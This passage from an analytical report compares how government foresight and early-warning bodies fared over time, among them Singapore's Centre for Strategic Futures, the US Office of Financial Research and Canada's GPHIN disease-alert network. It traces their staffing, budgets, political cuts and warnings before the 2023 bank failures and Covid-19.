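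The New York Times (2025) quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some of the office's studies went to only one or two people. If one of those readers was the defence secretary, a study could have changed a major decision without leaving a public trace. The secrecy could also have protected the office for years if its work was weak.

The table scores the American bodies by the four tests as of December 2026.

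| Body | Still exists | Keeps its resources | Keeps producing work | Work informs decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Yes, by law | No, about 900 to 1,100 staff in July 2026, down from nearly 2,000 | Partly | Weak evidence |
| National Counterterrorism Center | Yes, by law | Mostly | Probably, much of it secret | Unclear |
| CIA Red Cell | At least into the 2010s | Secret | Secret | Unclear |
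| Strategic Futures Group | No | No | No edition since 2021 | No |
| Office of Net Assessment | Apparently, after a closure | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |

The bodies created after the attacks have not clearly proved more durable than older ones. The Office of Net Assessment operated for 52 years before its closure, and the *Global Trends* series ran for 24 years from its first edition to its last, while ODNI kept its full size for about 20. The clearest advantage of the post-attack bodies is legal, since abolishing ODNI or the counterterrorism center would take a vote of Congress, whereas a memo closed the Office of Net Assessment.

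Trump's distrust of the intelligence agencies, which dates from their findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election, is a better explanation for these cuts than a change of party. Lewis found such changes very dangerous to American agencies, but Republican presidents were in office when ODNI and the Office of Net Assessment began, and a Republican administration cut both. A different Republican president might have left them alone.

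### Singapore's search for weak signals

In December 2001 Singapore's security service arrested members of Jemaah Islamiyah, a militant network in South-East Asia, who were planning truck bombings of Western embassies and other targets. In 2003 SARS infected 238 people in Singapore and killed 33. These were very different threats, and the government had not been looking for either in the right places.

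In 2004 Singapore's government launched the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme inside the secretariat that coordinates national security. The programme gave analysts in different agencies software for sharing reports and looking for links between them. It covered disease and other dangers as well as terrorism. Its designers took some ideas from Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large amounts of data for signs of terrorist plots. The US Congress stopped funding that project in 2003 after an outcry over privacy.

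Singapore was already practising foresight before the crises. According to the School of International Futures, its defence ministry used scenario planning in the 1980s and opened an office for it in 1991. The office moved to the prime minister's department in 1995 and became the Strategic Policy Office in 2003. The crises added a search for unexpected threats to a system based mostly on scenarios, and gave foresight a larger place in national security.

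The scanning staff soon found that scenarios are better at exploring known uncertainties than at finding surprises. In 2009 they put together a wider set of methods called Scenario Planning Plus, which officials use to examine both likely and unlikely developments. The Centre for Strategic Futures was then set up to spread such methods beyond security. The centre says it was founded in 2009, while the School of International Futures gives 2010. In 2015 the centre joined the strategy group in the prime minister's office.

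Ministries use the scenarios to test their plans. The finance ministry has had a foresight unit, which works on the budget, since 2010. A network led by the head of the civil service introduces senior officials to emerging issues. The civil service college teaches foresight, and officials think the skill helps them win promotion, so ambitious people have a reason to take it seriously even in years without a crisis.

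Singapore does well on the four tests, but not perfectly. Its centre still exists and appears on Ross Dawson's 2026 list. The 2015 move kept the centre close to the prime minister, whereas Germany's foresight work moved away from its chancellor ten years later. The centre has produced work regularly, including a biennial conference week that it ran with the national security secretariat in 2019. The evidence on resources is thinner, because there is no record of staff and budgets over time to compare with ODNI's figures.

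Singapore's use of foresight is better documented than that of most countries, but the evidence is still indirect. The finance unit's role in the budget gives foresight a way to influence decisions, but does not show which decisions changed. The School of International Futures gives Singapore its top score for foresight activity, but it chose Singapore, like its other cases, partly for the country's reputation.

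Covid-19 was a harder test for Singapore. The country had planned for a new epidemic since SARS and kept deaths low, but in 2020 the virus spread through the crowded dormitories where about 300,000 migrant workers lived. These workers accounted for more than nine in ten of the country's confirmed cases that year. Planners had anticipated an epidemic but either missed the risk of rapid spread in the dormitories or failed to act on it. The government later asked Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, to lead a review of its response.

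### Why Singapore's foresight has continued

Ho also helps explain why the system survived. He was one of the officials behind the horizon-scanning programme and led the civil service from 2005 to 2010, during which the Centre for Strategic Futures opened. The School of International Futures credits a "very senior champion" with bringing foresight into every post he held. The centre has nevertheless continued for more than fifteen years since Ho left that post. By the time he left, foresight was part of training, promotion and budgeting, so it no longer depended on one person's support.

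The centre also mixes projects on the distant future with others on fairly near-term questions, because it needs results that ministries can apply now. This reduces the risk that officials will see its work as irrelevant, though it may also pull staff away from the remote dangers that nobody else is studying. The outbreaks and terrorist threats that followed SARS have also helped sustain the system, so it is impossible to say how much of it would have lasted with only the crises of 2001 to 2003 behind it.

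The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, so a new prime minister inherits colleagues, plans and advisers from the same party and has little reason to treat a foresight office as an opponent's project. Lawrence Wong had been a minister for years when he took over in 2024. The accusation of serving the previous government's politics, which destroyed the American Strategic Futures Group, would make little sense in Singapore.

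Neighbouring Malaysia also had a powerful champion of foresight, the prime minister's science adviser Omar Abdul Rahman, and one coalition and its predecessor governed the country from independence in 1957 until 2018. When the coalition lost an election for the first time in 2018, the science adviser's office closed. The new government also dropped the previous prime minister's long-term plan for 2050, and a technology think tank that did much of the country's foresight moved from the prime minister's department to a ministry. But a separate study by the national science academy became a basis for the new government's science policy.

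Foresight units can last without one-party rule, though. Policy Horizons Canada grew out of a research unit that dates back to 1996, and together they have lasted through changes of governing party. A committee of senior civil servants oversees Policy Horizons, and departments ask it for work, so it has supporters who stay when ministers leave. Not every Canadian unit has this protection, and the health department's foresight team, which opened in 2006, closed in 2009.

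Long rule by one party may also weaken foresight, because officials who expect the same leaders to be in charge in ten years may hesitate to study futures in which those leaders have failed or lost power. Singapore's centre has always worked under governments led by its founders' party, so its survival so far is only partial evidence that the practice itself is secure.

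## Financial early-warning offices after 2008

The US Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) as an early-warning office after the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike Singapore's centre, the OFR has twice had to work under a government that opposed its founders, and each time it lost about half its staff. These losses are easy to trace because the OFR publishes its staff numbers and spending every year.

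During the crisis, American officials discovered how little data they had on the financial system outside ordinary banks, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*. Each regulator watched its own part of the industry, and nobody was responsible for the whole. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main post-crisis reform law, set up two bodies to address these problems. The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings the heads of the financial regulators together under the treasury secretary to identify and respond to threats. The Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, supplies the council with data and research.

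The law requires OFR to collect financial data in standard formats, study risks that could spread through the whole system, build tools for monitoring them, and report to Congress every year. OFR can compel firms to provide data, but it cannot order a bank to hold more capital or a hedge fund to borrow less. The law also gives OFR's director a six-year term so that the post can span a change of president. No director has served a full term, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

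OFR's best-documented achievement is collecting data on repos, short-term loans in which the borrower hands over securities, such as government bonds, and promises to buy them back, often the next day. Investment banks depended on these loans before 2008 and ran into trouble when lenders withdrew. OFR began collecting data in 2019 on repos that pass through a clearing house, and in December 2024 on those that two firms arrange directly. The second collection lets regulators see more than $5 trillion of lending, in addition to the $7 trillion they could already see.

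The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses data from the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to help calculate a benchmark interest rate that replaced the discredited Libor. This is stronger evidence of use than most foresight bodies can offer, although the bank can use the data without heeding any warning.

### Bank fees in place of an annual budget

The Federal Reserve paid for OFR until July 2012. Since then the money has come from fees on large bank holding companies, currently those with more than $250 billion in assets. The office can carry over what it doesn't spend. The director sets the budget in consultation with the treasury secretary, and Congress does not vote on it.

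Cutting OFR saves taxpayers almost nothing, because most of the saving goes to the banks that pay its fees. Treasury expected to collect $52 million in fees for 2027, down from $94 million in 2025. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* makes the same point about the 2026 layoffs.

One official estimate seems to contradict this. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that a 2025 House proposal to cap the fees would reduce the deficit by $292 million over ten years. But that proposal would also have moved the fund's surplus into the government's general account, which an ordinary staff cut does not do. Lower fees also raise banks' taxable profits, and the extra tax may explain some of the remaining reduction.

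Fee funding protected OFR from annual appropriations in Congress but not from the Treasury, which houses the office and has a say in its budget. It therefore seems to have given OFR only part of the financial independence that helped British executive agencies survive. When OFR announced layoffs in March 2026, it told employees that the Treasury's decision to shrink the office's 2026 budget had made the layoffs necessary.

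### Staff and spending since 2011

The table gives staff in full-time equivalents (one equals one person working full time for a year) and spending in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. American fiscal years end on 30 September. The planned figures are the earliest estimates found that cover both staff and spending for the office alone.

| Fiscal year | Planned staff | Actual staff | Planned spending | Actual spending |
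|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | – | 19, with the council's | – | 11.3 |
| 2012 | – | 65 | – | 39.6 |
| 2013 | 167 | 127 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| 2014 | 250 | 166 | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| 2015 | – | 194 | – | 84.7 |
| 2016 | – | 208 | – | 94.9 |
| 2017 | – | 219 | – | 89.2 |
| 2018 | 190 | 185 | 83.0 | 76.0 |
| 2019 | 140 | 105 | 75.3 | 59.9 |
| 2020 | 145 | 102 | 75.3 | 63.1 |
| 2021 | 145 | 111 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
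| 2022 | 145 | 119 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| 2023 | 148 | 134 | 101.3 | 98.9 |
| 2024 | 184 | 162 | 105.7 | 119.1 |
| 2025 | 231 | 189 | 124.6 | 100.5 |
| 2026 | 72 | – | 85.5 | – |
| 2027 | 72 | – | 62.0 | – |

The 2011 figures come from the Treasury Department's *Financial Research Fund*, which lists them as enacted, so actual spending may have differed slightly. Those for 2012 are in the Office of Financial Research's *FY 2014 President's Budget*, and those for 2013 to 2017 are in its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Report and Plan FY 2019*. The 2020 edition of that justification covers 2018, and the Treasury Department's *Office of Financial Research* and its next edition cover 2019 and 2020. Those from 2021 on are in the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Some of the plans come from the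 office's budget requests for 2024 and 2026.

The first large cut to the Office of Financial Research began under Steven Mnuchin, President Trump's first treasury secretary. Managers told staff in January 2018 to expect layoffs, and about 40 people were losing their jobs that August, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Office of Financial Research Facing Layoffs* (2018), which cites Reuters. Many others had already left. Kutler's *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (2026) puts the workforce at 210 before fiscal 2018 and 152 after it, with the 40 posts still to be cut.

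The Treasury planned to cut OFR to 140 staff in 2019, but the office ended up with 105 because a hiring freeze left vacancies open while people were leaving. OFR then expected to refill its critical posts within 12 to 18 months and settle at 145 staff. It did not pass 145 until 2024, about four years late. People who understand both financial markets and large databases are hard to replace, and an office that has just laid people off is probably less attractive to applicants.

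Under Janet Yellen, President Biden's treasury secretary, OFR grew again. Spending in 2024 was its highest ever in cash terms, though about 4 per cent below the 2016 peak after inflation. Its staff began growing in 2021, so the bank failures of 2023 did not start the growth.

The full-time equivalents are averages for the whole year, so they don't show how fast the office shrank in 2025. It had 188 employees in October 2024, 205 in January 2025 and 109 at the end of September, according to OFR's annual report, quoted by Kutler. About 30 per cent of the staff had accepted a government offer to resign in return for months of paid leave, and others left without it. About 100 remained in March 2026, when the Treasury announced the layoffs, which were due to take effect by mid-May.

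The target is 70 employees, plus two lawyers from elsewhere in the Treasury. The $85.5 million planned for 2026 includes $13.7 million in payments to departing staff, so it is more than an office of that size costs. If the cut goes further than planned, as it did in 2019, the number could fall well below 72.

OFR grew for six years after it opened, halved over the next two, nearly doubled over the following six and then halved again in eight months. This record does not fit the decay formula, in which capacity surges and then fades steadily while no new crisis occurs. The turning points follow changes of the party in the White House, which Lewis found dangerous to American agencies in general. The budget documents do contain a counterpart to the formula's permanent floor. In 2025 Treasury aimed to cut outside spending to what would "fulfill the minimum statutory requirements of the Office".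 The law requires a data centre and a research centre, so both remain, but it sets no minimum staffing level for them.

### The attempt to abolish the office in 2025

Republicans in Congress had tried to close OFR before. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have eliminated it, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced others in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but none became law.

In May 2025 the House tried a less direct method in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the president's main tax and spending bill. The House text would have capped the combined fees for OFR and the council at the council's own three-year average budget, about $16 million. The two bodies expected to spend $136 million that year. The council could have kept its usual budget only if OFR received nothing. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, proposed the same text in the Senate and described it as eliminating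 the office.

The Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority, but only if each provision is mainly about the budget. Its parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, decided that this provision did not qualify, and it was left out of the final law. The Treasury went ahead with reducing the office to 72 posts, which did not require a vote.

Supporters of abolition argue mainly that OFR duplicates work done elsewhere. They have a point about its publications. The Federal Reserve has its own financial stability division and reports on financial stability twice a year, the council publishes an annual report, and academics study the same questions. The Congressional Research Service reviewed each of OFR's outputs and concluded that others could probably replace much of the research and many of the monitoring tools. The exception was the data on repos that firms arrange directly with each other.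 Another agency would have to take over that collection and would need the legal authority to do so.

Duplication may be a fair reason for a smaller office, but it does not explain why the data work, which nobody else duplicates, was cut the most. The plan for 2026 reduces the data centre from 29 full-time equivalents to 10 and the technology centre, which helps to collect and maintain the data, from 68 to 22. Research, where the overlap is greatest, falls from 40 to 24. Former and current employees told Government Executive that the data team was already down to a few people. The Treasury also closed a shared computing platform, opened in 2023, on which the council's agencies could analyse each other's data.

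Critics have also accused OFR of collecting too much data from firms, putting privacy and security at risk. The law allows it to collect data from any American financial institution on the council's behalf. Kutler notes that it has never had a data breach, but the concern is still reasonable because a single store of sensitive data would attract hackers. Others object that OFR can set its own fees without a vote in Congress. The Trump administration proposed in 2018 and again in 2019 to put OFR under annual appropriations, which would have addressed that complaint without abolishing the office.

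In June 2025, dozens of former officials and academics defended the office in a letter to Congress, including Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve in 2008, Yellen, and Richard Berner, OFR's first director. They argued that financial crises cost far more than the office and that recovery from them is slow. Yellen and Berner had built up the office they were defending, and the cost of a crisis shows OFR's value only if the office makes a crisis less likely, which no one has shown. An employee gave Government Executive a harsher explanation, that the administration does not want anyone to point out the risks. Treasury did not respond to the publication's request for comment.

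OFR is still producing work. In its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, which covers the year it lost nearly half its staff, it warns of rapidly rising hedge fund borrowing and unusually optimistic investors. Its staff summarised the report's findings in March 2026 in *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (Bright and Hamandi, 2026). The office also answered all of the council's research requests on time every year from 2021 to 2025. But regulators wrote OFR's data standards into their rules seven times in 2024 and not once in 2025, which the office attributes to the administration's deregulation policy.

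### A new definition of financial stability

The council that receives OFR's work has changed more in what it looks for than in its size. It is small, with the equivalent of 36 full-time staff in 2024, and has little power of its own. It can place a large nonbank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision, and did so with four firms in 2013 and 2014, but a court overturned one decision and the council reversed the other three by 2018. Otherwise it mostly makes recommendations. In 15 years it has used its formal procedure for recommending new rules to an agency only once, for money market funds in 2012.

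The Financial Stability Oversight Council's main regular product is an annual report. Earlier reports ran to hundreds of pages and reviewed every part of the financial system for weaknesses, often listing the same ones each year. The *2025 Annual Report* has fewer than 80 pages before its endnotes. It makes recommendations on four priorities: the market for government debt, cyberattacks, bank regulation, and artificial intelligence. A second part describes other markets, such as commercial property and investment funds, that the council will keep watching but makes no recommendations about.

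Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave two reasons for the change. One was that earlier reports lacked focus. According to the minutes of the December meeting (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2025), he complained that they had treated nearly every sector, major market and major institution as a vulnerability. The Congressional Research Service had made a similar criticism two weeks earlier, writing that "By identifying every potential threat, nothing is prioritized."

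His other reason was that stability depends on economic growth and economic security, meaning secure domestic production and reliable access to foreign resources. When incomes rise, debts become easier to repay and banks have more profit to absorb losses. He argues that regulators usually weigh the cost of one rule at a time and miss the combined burden. The council will therefore look for both dangers in the markets and rules that hold back growth.

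This second argument is weaker. Growth makes debts safer, but a lending boom also produces growth while it lasts, as it did before 2008. Relaxing a rule may increase lending now and losses later, so a council that wants both growth and safety has to choose between them. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, denied that the aims compete and said monitoring would continue. The working group on artificial intelligence will show how the two aims fit together in practice, since its job is to find both risks in the technology and rules that discourage banks from using it.

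The council also discussed returning to its stricter 2019 conditions for placing firms under supervision, under which it would look for potential "severe" rather than "significant" damage to the economy. The same proposal would let the council vote to send an agency a written request to deal with a particular risk. If members use these requests, the council's warnings could have more force than they have had.

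Changes of government have shifted the council's attention before. Mnuchin reportedly told Congress that climate change was outside its remit. Yellen made it a major subject and set up two committees on it, which the council disbanded under Bessent in September 2025. Cybersecurity has stayed on the council's list throughout. A risk seems more likely to stay there when neither party has made it a political cause.

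### What the watchers had flagged before March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were close to zero. Rates rose steeply in 2022 and the bonds lost value. After the bank sold some of them at a loss in March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Signature Bank failed that weekend and First Republic in May. The three were among the four largest bank failures in American history.

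The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2022 annual report described, in a box on page 38, the risk that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators took no public action until banks failed in March 2023. Federal Reserve examiners had privately criticised Silicon Valley Bank's handling of interest-rate risk but did not make it fix the problem in time. The Office of Financial Research published its annual report on 12 January 2023. The press release headline listed inflation, tighter credit and geopolitical uncertainty as threats, which was correct but too general to point to a particular bank.

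OFR had about 134 staff at the time, fewer than in 2017, but a larger office would probably not have changed the outcome. The warning existed, and the people who could act on it did not. A possible explanation from the Congressional Research Service is that acting on a warning imposes a definite cost on the industry while the danger is still uncertain and nobody has yet lost money.

Bank stress tests avoid part of this problem because their results have automatic consequences. Every year the Federal Reserve calculates how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the result helps set how much capital each must hold. But a test can only reveal risks that its scenario includes. The severe scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates near zero, but rates rose sharply that year. Silicon Valley Bank was not tested either. Congress had relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks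 in 2018, and the Federal Reserve's timetable put the bank's first supervisory test in 2024. In September 2022 the Bank of England chose a better scenario, in which its main interest rate rose to 6 per cent, but it did not publish the results until July 2023.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has more power than the American council. The law made it permanent in 2013, and it can order British regulators to use certain tools and sets a capital buffer that banks must build up in good times. It must also meet at least four times a year and publish two stability reports, so, like the Finnish Committee for the Future, it always has work to do. In July 2022 it decided to double the buffer to 2 per cent from the following summer, which would have made banks safer against losses of any kind. The increase was not aimed at runs like the one that brought down Silicon Valley Bank, whose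 British subsidiary HSBC bought for £1.

The committee had faced a harder test the previous autumn. In 2018 it had drawn attention to pension funds that borrowed heavily to invest in government bonds. When bond prices collapsed in September 2022, those funds had to sell quickly, and the Bank of England stepped in to buy. The committee had identified the danger, but many of the funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, outside its powers.

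The International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, run the Early Warning Exercise, the post-2008 financial early-warning effort closest to foresight in the strict sense. The G20 governments asked for it in November 2008. Twice a year, officials brief finance ministers and central bank governors on unlikely but very damaging events. The briefings are confidential so that officials can speak frankly without frightening markets. The exercise has a fixed date and a senior audience, which most foresight units would like to have, but outsiders cannot check whether the October 2022 edition covered bank runs or whether any minister acted on it.

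The European Systemic Risk Board gave the clearest public warning. The European Union set it up in 2010, with a secretariat at the European Central Bank, to watch the financial system as a whole. It cannot make rules, but it can issue warnings, as well as recommendations that recipients must either follow or explain why they have not. Before 2022 its warnings covered particular problems, such as overheated housing markets. In September 2022 it issued its first general warning about the EU financial system, citing risks including sharp falls in asset prices and urging banks and authorities to prepare for severe outcomes.

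No large bank in the EU failed the following spring, but the warning probably contributed little to this because it came only six months earlier. EU law required all banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. The United States had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from its version of that rule.

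## Disease-warning units after SARS, Ebola, MERS and Covid-19

Disease-warning units face outbreaks every few years, whereas financial early-warning offices have faced few large crises since 2008. In 2020, Covid-19 tested nearly all the disease-warning units at once. Witek and Schwartz compared how Canada, the United States and South Korea had prepared for it. SARS had infected 374 people in Toronto and killed 44 of them. Ebola had alarmed the United States in 2014, although it spread only twice inside the country. MERS had killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015.

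From March 2020 the two researchers followed three newspapers through daily alerts. They also searched for government reports and academic papers on what each country had learned from its outbreak and how it had prepared for the next. A local informant checked their findings on South Korea. They concluded that South Korea had mostly kept its precautions, but that precautions had eroded in Canada and the United States, where political disorder also kept the government from carrying out its existing plans.

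The comparison is useful, but it covers only three countries, and the researchers knew how each was faring as they worked. Knowing that hospitals ran out of masks, for example, makes a researcher more likely to look for a neglected stockpile. The evidence for Canada is also mostly about stockpiles and disease alerts, while the evidence for South Korea is mostly about testing, hospitals and public behaviour. Witek and Schwartz acknowledge that journalists had investigated the two North American governments more closely than South Korea's.

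These studies also covered only countries that had recently had an outbreak, so they cannot show what a government without one would have done. New Zealand never had a large outbreak of SARS, MERS or Ebola, yet it kept Covid-19 deaths very low in 2020.

### Canada's disease-alert network

Canada had an early-warning office before SARS. In 1994 Ronald St. John, a Canadian health official, followed an outbreak of pneumonic plague in India on television from Ottawa and saw that news reports could reveal an epidemic faster than official channels. Canada's health department and the World Health Organization (WHO) began a prototype of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 1997 and put it into use in 1999.

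Software at GPHIN, Canada's disease-warning unit, collects about 7,000 news articles a day and discards half of them. Analysts, who read nine languages between them, go through the rest. Bloodworth, Breton and Gully (2021), in *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report*, describe two main products, a daily report for just under 500 Canadian officials and email alerts. Each alert covers a single worrying event and goes at once to nearly 1,000 subscribers, more than half of them abroad.

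SARS gave this small office much more influence. Its monitoring during the epidemic contributed to a revision of the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks. Until 2007 the WHO could act only on official information from governments. The new rules let it ask a country to explain a news report. This change is one of the more durable effects of SARS, because nearly 200 countries would have to agree to reverse it.

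In 2004 Canada also created the Public Health Agency of Canada, which took over GPHIN. The network's next fifteen years are unusually well documented, thanks to the review by Bloodworth and colleagues, which the health minister requested in 2020, and an audit by the Auditor General of Canada (2021). The alert counts for 2009, 2013, 2019 and 2020 in the table come from the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, and spending is in millions of Canadian dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

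| Fiscal year | Staff | Estimated spending | Alerts in the calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 15.1 | 2.3 | 887 |
| 2013–14 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 198 |
| 2015–16 | 12.8 | 4.1 | 21 to 61 |
| 2018–19 | 12.3 | 2.5 | 21 to 61 |
| 2019–20 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2020–21 | 12.2 | 2.7 | 2 |

Alerts peaked during H1N1 in 2009 and an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in 2013, so a fall after each is natural. The fall in 2019 has another cause. According to the Auditor General, in 2018 the agency began requiring senior managers to approve each alert, and did not tell subscribers. Witek and Schwartz, drawing on a Globe and Mail investigation, add that managers told analysts in late 2018 to concentrate on domestic issues.

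Staff numbers had fallen by a third over nine years, from a peak of 16.4 in 2010–11, but alerts fell by at least 95 per cent in a single year. Budget figures would have shown almost no sign of the drop in alerts, and spending even rose slightly in the year they stopped.

The agency lost its means of warning other countries quickly, but GPHIN's analysts kept reading the news and sending the daily report. Most of the report's readers said in a 2019 survey that they were satisfied with it. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2020) therefore went too far in reporting that GPHIN had been "effectively shut down" in May 2019, as did Witek and Schwartz in calling the change a dismantling of Canada's pandemic radar.

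The reviewers found no written record of who had asked for the pause in alerts, when, or why. They heard that some senior officials worried that foreign readers might mistake an alert for the Canadian government's official position. Some of the managers directly above GPHIN could not describe what alerts were for or who received them. This is close to the institutional amnesia that Pollitt described. Fifteen years after SARS, managers saw the alerts as a possible embarrassment to the government and did not know why GPHIN issued them.

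The rest of Canada's preparations decayed in more ordinary ways. About a decade after SARS, a budget law took control of staff and money away from the chief public health officer and left the post with an advisory role. Spending on warehouses for the emergency stockpile fell from $7.7 million in 2010–11 to $2.5 million in 2019, when closing one warehouse led to the disposal of two million expired masks. The agency was supposed to review its main emergency strategy at least every two years but last did so in 2016, and its emergency response plan dated from 2013. It had planned a large national exercise for 2020, but the pandemic began before the exercise could take place.

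Some of what was missing in 2020 had never been in place. In 2008 the Auditor General recommended that the agency agree with the provinces on what infectious disease data they should send. They still had not finished when Covid-19 arrived, seventeen years after SARS. In terms of the decay formula, the surge after SARS never reached this part of the system.

### Whether the missing alert mattered

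GPHIN detected Covid-19 at 10.30 on the evening of 30 December 2019, when the analyst on duty found a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The next morning's daily report passed it on to Canadian officials, and by 1 January the agency's president and chief public health officer were acting on it. BlueDot, a private company, and ProMED, a volunteer network, found the outbreak on the same day as GPHIN. Bloodworth and colleagues saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found it earlier, although they relied partly on the analysts' own search of their older data.

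The agency never issued an alert about the virus. Its officials told the Auditor General that an alert was unnecessary because other international sources had already spread the news. They were probably right about this outbreak, but their reasoning is a poor argument for the approval rule, since the next outbreak might appear first in a newspaper that only GPHIN's analysts read.

Canada's more serious failure came at the next step, risk assessment. After officials activated the emergency plan in January, guidance called for an assessment of whether the disease could become a pandemic and how it would affect Canada. The agency instead used a trial method designed to rate the risk on a given day. It produced five ratings between January and mid-March, and the first four put the impact at low. The agency raised the rating to high on 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases.

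The monitoring had worked, and the problem was in risk assessment. GPHIN was separate from the agency's other surveillance programmes and had weak links with the people who assessed risk, and expanding it would not have fixed those weaknesses.

GPHIN's scientists have proposed protecting the unit by moving it to a university, where it could warn the world without managers' permission. The move would put it even further from the officials who assess threats to Canada. Bloodworth and colleagues recommended keeping it in the agency, because surveillance is a basic responsibility of government, and connecting it better to risk assessment. Keeping it there could make it easier for managers to stop its alerts.

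### The repair and its expiry date

The Public Health Agency of Canada's summary page, *Independent review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)*, reports that the review made 36 recommendations. The agency has carried out many of them. Its *Evaluation of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Program (2019-2020 to 2023-2024)* (2025) reports that GPHIN now works alongside the agency's classified intelligence teams and has doubled its users to more than 1,700. A new centre collects signals from across the agency into a weekly threat report. It produced 93 of these reports and 14 risk assessments in its first two years, which addresses the main failure of 2020. The agency evaluated itself, but was frank about what went wrong.

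The Public Health Agency of Canada planned to spend $12.8 million on improving its Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 2022–23 and 2023–24, but spent $6.9 million. In April 2024, 7 of the 25 planned improvements were behind schedule, and a new software platform was late. The main reason was that the money was temporary. The agency could offer only fixed-term jobs, which skilled people were reluctant to take, and some recruits then waited about six months for security clearance, which left little of the funded period by the time they could start.

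The government's original decision set the special funding to end in 2024–25, five years after the pandemic began. But the regular budget for emergency preparedness and response rose from $22 million in 2019–20 to $103 million in 2023–24, so some of the gain may have become permanent. That budget covers the stockpile and operations centres as well as GPHIN.

It is too early to tell how much will survive. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2026) expects to cut spending by $12.7 million in 2026–27 and by $88.8 million in 2028–29, the latter nearly 6 per cent of its current total. It says the cuts will spare essential work and affect about 53 of its 2,854 posts. It still promises early detection of threats at home and abroad, and says it will publish a new national pandemic plan in 2026–27, more than six years after Covid-19 reached Canada.

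### The White House directorate

After Ebola, President Obama's staff created a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council, which coordinates the departments on the president's behalf. In 2016 they wrote a playbook that set out, step by step, what the federal government should do in an epidemic, including buying protective equipment early. In January 2017 they held a pandemic exercise for the incoming Trump administration. The new administration dissolved the directorate in 2018.

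Officials have defended the decision. Tim Morrison, who ran the directorate that took over the work, argued in March 2020 that the White House had merged three overlapping directorates into one and that the biodefence staff had continued their work. The same administration published a Global Health Security Strategy in May 2019. It also extended American support for an international programme that helps countries detect outbreaks, though funding for global health security halved that year.

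On the evidence available, the merger kept much of the expertise but lost the clear line of responsibility. The directorate existed mainly to make one senior person responsible for epidemics, and a 2019 report cited by Witek and Schwartz found that it was unclear who in the White House would be in charge if a grave pandemic threat appeared. Merging offices can still be reasonable, since it can preserve the work and a White House staff that grows after every crisis needs cutting at some point. We can't know whether the directorate would have changed the response in 2020, because its head would still have had to persuade the same president.

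### Pandemic modelling, virus hunting and an exercise

The Department of Homeland Security began analysing in 2005 how a pandemic would affect hospitals, transport and other essential services. Analysts at several national laboratories ran models on supercomputers and updated them every year. The 2015 edition warned of shortages of vaccines, protective equipment and ventilators. The work stopped in 2017 because officials disagreed about whether it was worth doing. When Covid-19 arrived, the department had trouble finding the old reports.

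This is a clearer loss than the White House merger because no other office took over the models. It also had little to do with the quiet years that the theory of atrophy blames, because the Ebola epidemic had ended only the year before. A yearly report on a disaster that has not happened is easy to question in any year because its cost is easier to see than its benefit, as Freudenburg noted of precautions.

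PREDICT, a virus-hunting programme of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), has a more mixed record. From 2009 its scientists took samples from bats, rodents and other animals, mostly in poorer countries, and trained local laboratories to test the samples. Kemenesi and Kurucz (2025), in *The Wild Side of Science*, credit it with finding more than 900 unique viruses, including a new type of Ebola virus. Its funding ran out in 2019, at the end of its second five-year term, and USAID gave it a short emergency extension when Covid-19 spread.

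PREDICT catalogued animal viruses and was not designed to warn of outbreaks, though the timing of its closure looks terrible. A catalogue does not show which virus will infect people next, and ten years of sampling did not identify the one that caused Covid-19. PREDICT's laboratories were probably more useful than its catalogue. A successor, DEEP VZN, began in 2021 and closed early in 2023, under a Democratic president, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could start an outbreak. Some foresight programmes close because people have weighed their merits and decided against them.

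The best-known American warning came from *Crimson Contagion*, an exercise the US health department ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies, states and hospitals responded to an imaginary influenza virus that had started in China and, by the end of the scenario, had killed about 586,000 Americans. Federal agencies argued over who was in charge, states and hospitals could not find out what equipment the government had stockpiled, and cities made their own decisions about closing schools.

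The draft report of October 2019 described a federal government short of money, preparation and coordination, and the same problems recurred a few months later. The exercise produced good work, but the government did not use it. Officials could not have rebuilt a stockpile or settled arguments between departments in three or four months. But the warnings about equipment were much older. The government had handed out more than 85 million high-grade masks during H1N1 in 2009 and never replaced them, through seven years of a Democratic administration and three of a Republican one.

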